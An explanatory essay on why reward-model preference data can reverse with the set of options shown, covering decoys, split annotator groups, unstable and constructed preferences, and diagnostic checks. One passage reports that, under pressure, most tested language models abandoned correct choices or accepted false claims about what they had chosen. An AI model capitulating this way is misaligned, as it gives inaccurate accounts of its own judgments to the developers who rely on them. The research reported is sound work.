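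Critics similarly argue that Sen's examples describe the options incompletely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and once we describe them that way, the guest's preferences no longer reverse. A reward model's input should therefore include any feature of the situation that matters. If a user has asked for the least technical of several explanations, for example, the input should include the other explanations.

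The main objection to learning how the winner depends on the menu is that some menu effects don't reflect good reasons. A decoy, the order of the responses and a warning can all produce the same pattern of votes, and by Sen's argument, we can't tell from the votes alone which effects are reasonable. A model that learned them all would also learn the annotators' mistakes. In the padded-answer example, there is no reason for the winner to depend on the menu, since the annotators' judgments of the direct and balanced answers never changed.

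This answer makes more sense for an AI system that chooses from a real, limited set of actions. Suppose an assistant books meeting rooms. For an informal chat that could happen in the cafeteria, it might reasonably book a room when two are free but leave the last free room for someone else. A purchasing assistant might buy a charger from an online seller, but avoid that seller if the same page lists obvious counterfeits. In both cases, the menu is a fact about the world when the system acts, and the user may want the system to take it into account.

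By contrast, a chatbot that writes one answer no longer has its training menu when the user asks a question, and it isn't limited to the responses on that menu. After reading the warning, for example, it could recommend bleach alone and tell the user never to mix it with vinegar. That answer might be better than all three originals.

An agent that responds to the whole menu can also choose badly because it misreads the menu. *Choice via AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that recommends an option from each menu but may misinterpret which options are on it. It analyzes when the agent will recommend only available options, follow the user's preferences and choose consistently. If the agent's choices satisfy menu independence, wrongly including an option it wouldn't choose doesn't change its choice. But the room-booking assistant, which responds to the whole menu, might take the last room because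 it wrongly believed that another was free.

### Separate answers for separate groups

In the padded-answer example, one group of annotators wants the direct answer and the other wants the balanced one. If the developer trains a separate reward model for each group, the padded answer can't reverse the order of the other two in either model, because the annotators within each group agree. The reversal appears only when the developer combines the groups into one score. One could therefore conclude that the model should learn how preferences vary, by predicting a range of values for each response or by serving each group separately.

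This works well when a chatbot knows which kind of answer the user wants, or can ask. Otherwise it still has to choose. It could give the direct answer 60% of the time and the balanced answer 40%, but some users would get the one they like less. Giving each group what it prefers isn't always desirable either. Xu and colleagues imagine a population of conservatives and liberals in which each group prefers political commentary that matches its own views. Separate models would give each group only that commentary.

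People may also disagree because they understood the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of annotators judging which response is more helpful. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. These annotators may have the same values, so the developer should ask a clearer question before building a model for each of them. Repeating the question won't reveal this problem if each annotator applies their interpretation consistently.

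In the mold case, training separate models would be a serious mistake, because the annotators all wanted a safe way to remove mold and differed only in what they knew. If half of them had read the warning and half hadn't, their votes would look like a split in preferences over bleach and vinegar. A developer who trained a model for each group would end up with one that recommends making a toxic gas.

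### Preferences formed on the spot

All four answers assume that annotators already have preferences for the developer to discover. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, and some had probably never had an opinion.

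Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before they decide how to combine annotators' votes. They distinguish answers that reflect a real preference from answers given by people with no preference, answers based on preferences that people construct on the spot, and errors caused by the task, such as careless reading.

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a set of conversations in which participants rated chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only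 the inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

In one example of a constructed preference, the same person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person could see the answer as either fair or evasive. An annotator could easily see the balanced answer in the padded-answer example the same way. If so, a third response might change their judgment by bringing one of those descriptions to mind.

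In another data set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for instructions on sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points. This doesn't prove that their judgments were better, since someone who rates almost everything as very harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

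*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One person chose an answer that linked the name "Lucifer" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, that person praised it as specific and accurate.

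This experiment shows that explanations are poor evidence of a firm preference, but not that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, and some explanations still matched the answer they had originally chosen. Other participants may have noticed the swap without saying so.

Unstable choices matter most when two responses are close in quality. Wu reversed the preferences in 30% of the training pairs for a reward model. The model still learned most of what it should have when the reversed pairs were those with the clearest difference in quality, but it learned almost nothing useful when they were the closest pairs. A third response is also most likely to change the result when a pair is close, so menu effects and unstable preferences may often affect the same data.

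Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, apparently because they could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu removed this reasoning from the conversation, the share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, most of the models usually gave in.

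### When a constructed preference deserves to be learned

The mold case shows that forming a preference on the spot isn't a fault in itself. The annotators had probably never thought about mixing bleach with vinegar before they read the warning. Their new preference was better than their old one because they based it on a relevant fact.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some constructed preferences are worth training on. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, for example, the developer can treat this as a weak preference for A. They exclude cases where people have no preference, and cases where the choice depends on features the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording or the order of the responses.

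This suggests two conditions for learning a preference. The annotator should have based the preference on something about the responses that will also matter to users, and the preference should survive changes that won't matter to them. A preference for the baking-soda answer meets both. It would remain if someone rewrote the warning, moved it elsewhere on the screen or removed it after the annotators had read it. A preference that appears only while a decoy is on the screen fails the second.

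A preference between the direct and balanced answers is harder to judge. An annotator might see the balanced answer as fair in one context and evasive in another, and both concerns are reasonable. Counting a single choice made in one context as a firm vote would overstate what the annotator has revealed. The developer could instead ask about each quality separately or record the preference as weak.

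### Finding the cause of a reversal

The right lesson therefore depends on why the winner changed, which a developer can often find out with a few checks.

| Cause | Check | What to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization or scoring rule | Keep every judgment the same, remove the third option and recalculate | The order under a rule and units fixed in advance |
| Too few votes | Resample the votes, or collect more direct comparisons of the two responses | Nothing about their order until it is stable |
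| A diverse population | See whether individuals keep the same order while the combined result changes | How preferences vary, or one score with a stated rule for combining them |
| A judge swayed by context | Repeat the comparison without the third response and with the order and wording changed | The preference that survives these changes, or a tie if none does |
| New information | Give the fact to new judges without the third response | The informed preference, and the fact itself |

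It makes sense to start with the first check because it needs no new data. The padded-answer example fails this check because the winner changes although every judgment stays the same. The example also has a second cause listed in the table, a diverse population. Fixing the scoring rule makes the result stable, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give the two annotators in the minority.

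Checks for context effects should use responses that are close in quality, because a developer who tests a judge only on pairs with a clear winner would miss them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had language models choose between two options and then swapped the options' positions. In 1,260 comparisons where one option was clearly better, position never determined the choice. The closer the two options were in value, the more often a model picked the same position both times.

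New information and a judge swayed by context are the hardest causes to distinguish, since people change their minds in both cases. A developer could randomly divide new annotators into three groups. One compares the bleach and baking-soda answers alone. Another also sees the rambling third response. The last sees just those two answers and a short note saying that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas. If the note changes people's preferences as much as the third response does, the information is probably the cause. If only the third response changes them, context is the more likely cause.

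The developer also has to check that the information is true. A third response that confidently described a made-up danger of baking soda could produce the same pattern in all three groups, and the model would then learn a preference based on a false claim.
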